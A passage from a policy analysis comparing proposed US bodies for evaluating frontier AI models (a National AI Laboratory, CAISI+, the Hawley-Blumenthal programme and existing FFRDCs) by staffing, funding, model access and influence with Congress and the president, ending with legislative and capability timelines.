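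The National AI Laboratory would help most with staffing, because a contractor can pay more and offer longer careers than the civil service. Its funding would be less secure, because each sponsoring agreement can last no more than five years before renewal and Congress would have to provide the money. The laboratory would have no right to examine closed models and no direct access to the president.

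CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and its reports to Congress might in time give it standing with senators too. The memo proposes authorising it for five years at first and making its core work permanent later. If companies stopped cooperating, however, it could end up advising the president on models that nobody in government had examined.

The Hawley-Blumenthal programme could demand almost anything from a company, but it has no stated budget and has an end date. It would send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight and update it every year, which should give the programme some standing with legislators. However, a report on how to regulate AI is different from a director's personal assurance that the country can accept a limit.

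Existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) meet the requirement for long-term staff better than any new body could at first. But they would gain no right to examine models, and because agencies would make the final decision, the assessors might remain almost unknown to the senators voting on a treaty.

These designs could work together. The Federation of American Scientists already suggests that the US centre should oversee the new laboratory. If Congress added the access rights in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the laboratory could hire the experts, the law could give them access to the models, and the head of the centre could take their findings to the president. The system would still lack experience of building frontier models, unless evaluators inside the companies gained some.

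Congress has taken no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since its introduction in September 2025, according to Legisletter's bill-tracker entry *S. 2938*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. A new FFRDC also takes about 18 months to set up, and CAISI+ would need at least that long to reach full strength. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in 18 months.
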